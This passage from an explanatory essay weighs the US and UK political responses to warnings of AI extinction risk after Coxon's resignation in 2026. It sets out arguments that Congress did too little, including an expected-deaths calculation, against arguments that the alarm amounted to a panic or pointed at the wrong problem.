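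The United States is also an unusual place to test them. Two large parties, the Senate's 60-vote rule and a presidential veto make division and delay more likely than in many other democracies. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence within days of Coxon's resignation, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" development. A British government with a solid majority could turn such ideas into law because it faces nothing like the 60-vote rule. Whether it did so or quickly forgot about them, the outcome would provide evidence about alarm that American events can't. Even the American effects of Coxon's resignation, the hacking incidents and a national election are hard to separate, because all three came so close together.

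### Too weak, or a panic

People who think the response was too weak base their case on what the experts themselves believe. The day after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring the warnings. Sanders argued in December that a state would close a restaurant whose food made customers sick, while Congress allows companies to build something that leading experts say could kill everyone. Nolan adds that on August 28, ten days after announcing its pause, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

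Their impatience is understandable given the size of the estimated risk. If Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction were spread evenly over a decade, each three months would carry a 0.25% chance. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 20 million expected deaths, more than enough to justify an emergency session of Congress. The risk is probably not spread evenly, and no law would remove all of it. But even if Hubinger's figure is 100 times too high, the same calculation gives 200,000 expected deaths every three months.

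Those who see a panic reject the starting figure. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for spreading fear. The Next Web took the warning seriously but cautions that personal probabilities for unprecedented events are not measurements, and notes that some researchers put the risk at effectively zero. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the Sanders–Casar ban would make some of today's AI illegal. If that is right, the bill would take away products people already rely on, the kind of overreaction opponents of alarm expect.

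Some critics think the alarm is focused on the wrong problem. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as the use of AI in war. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, doubts that Congress will restrain an industry that funds campaigns and helps write its own rules.

For frontier models, the evidence from the autumn supports the criticism that regulation is too weak more than the criticism that it is driven by panic, since Congress did not restrict them. The criticism about panic is stronger for data centers, because the new restrictions could deprive ordinary users of computing power while doing little about catastrophic risk.
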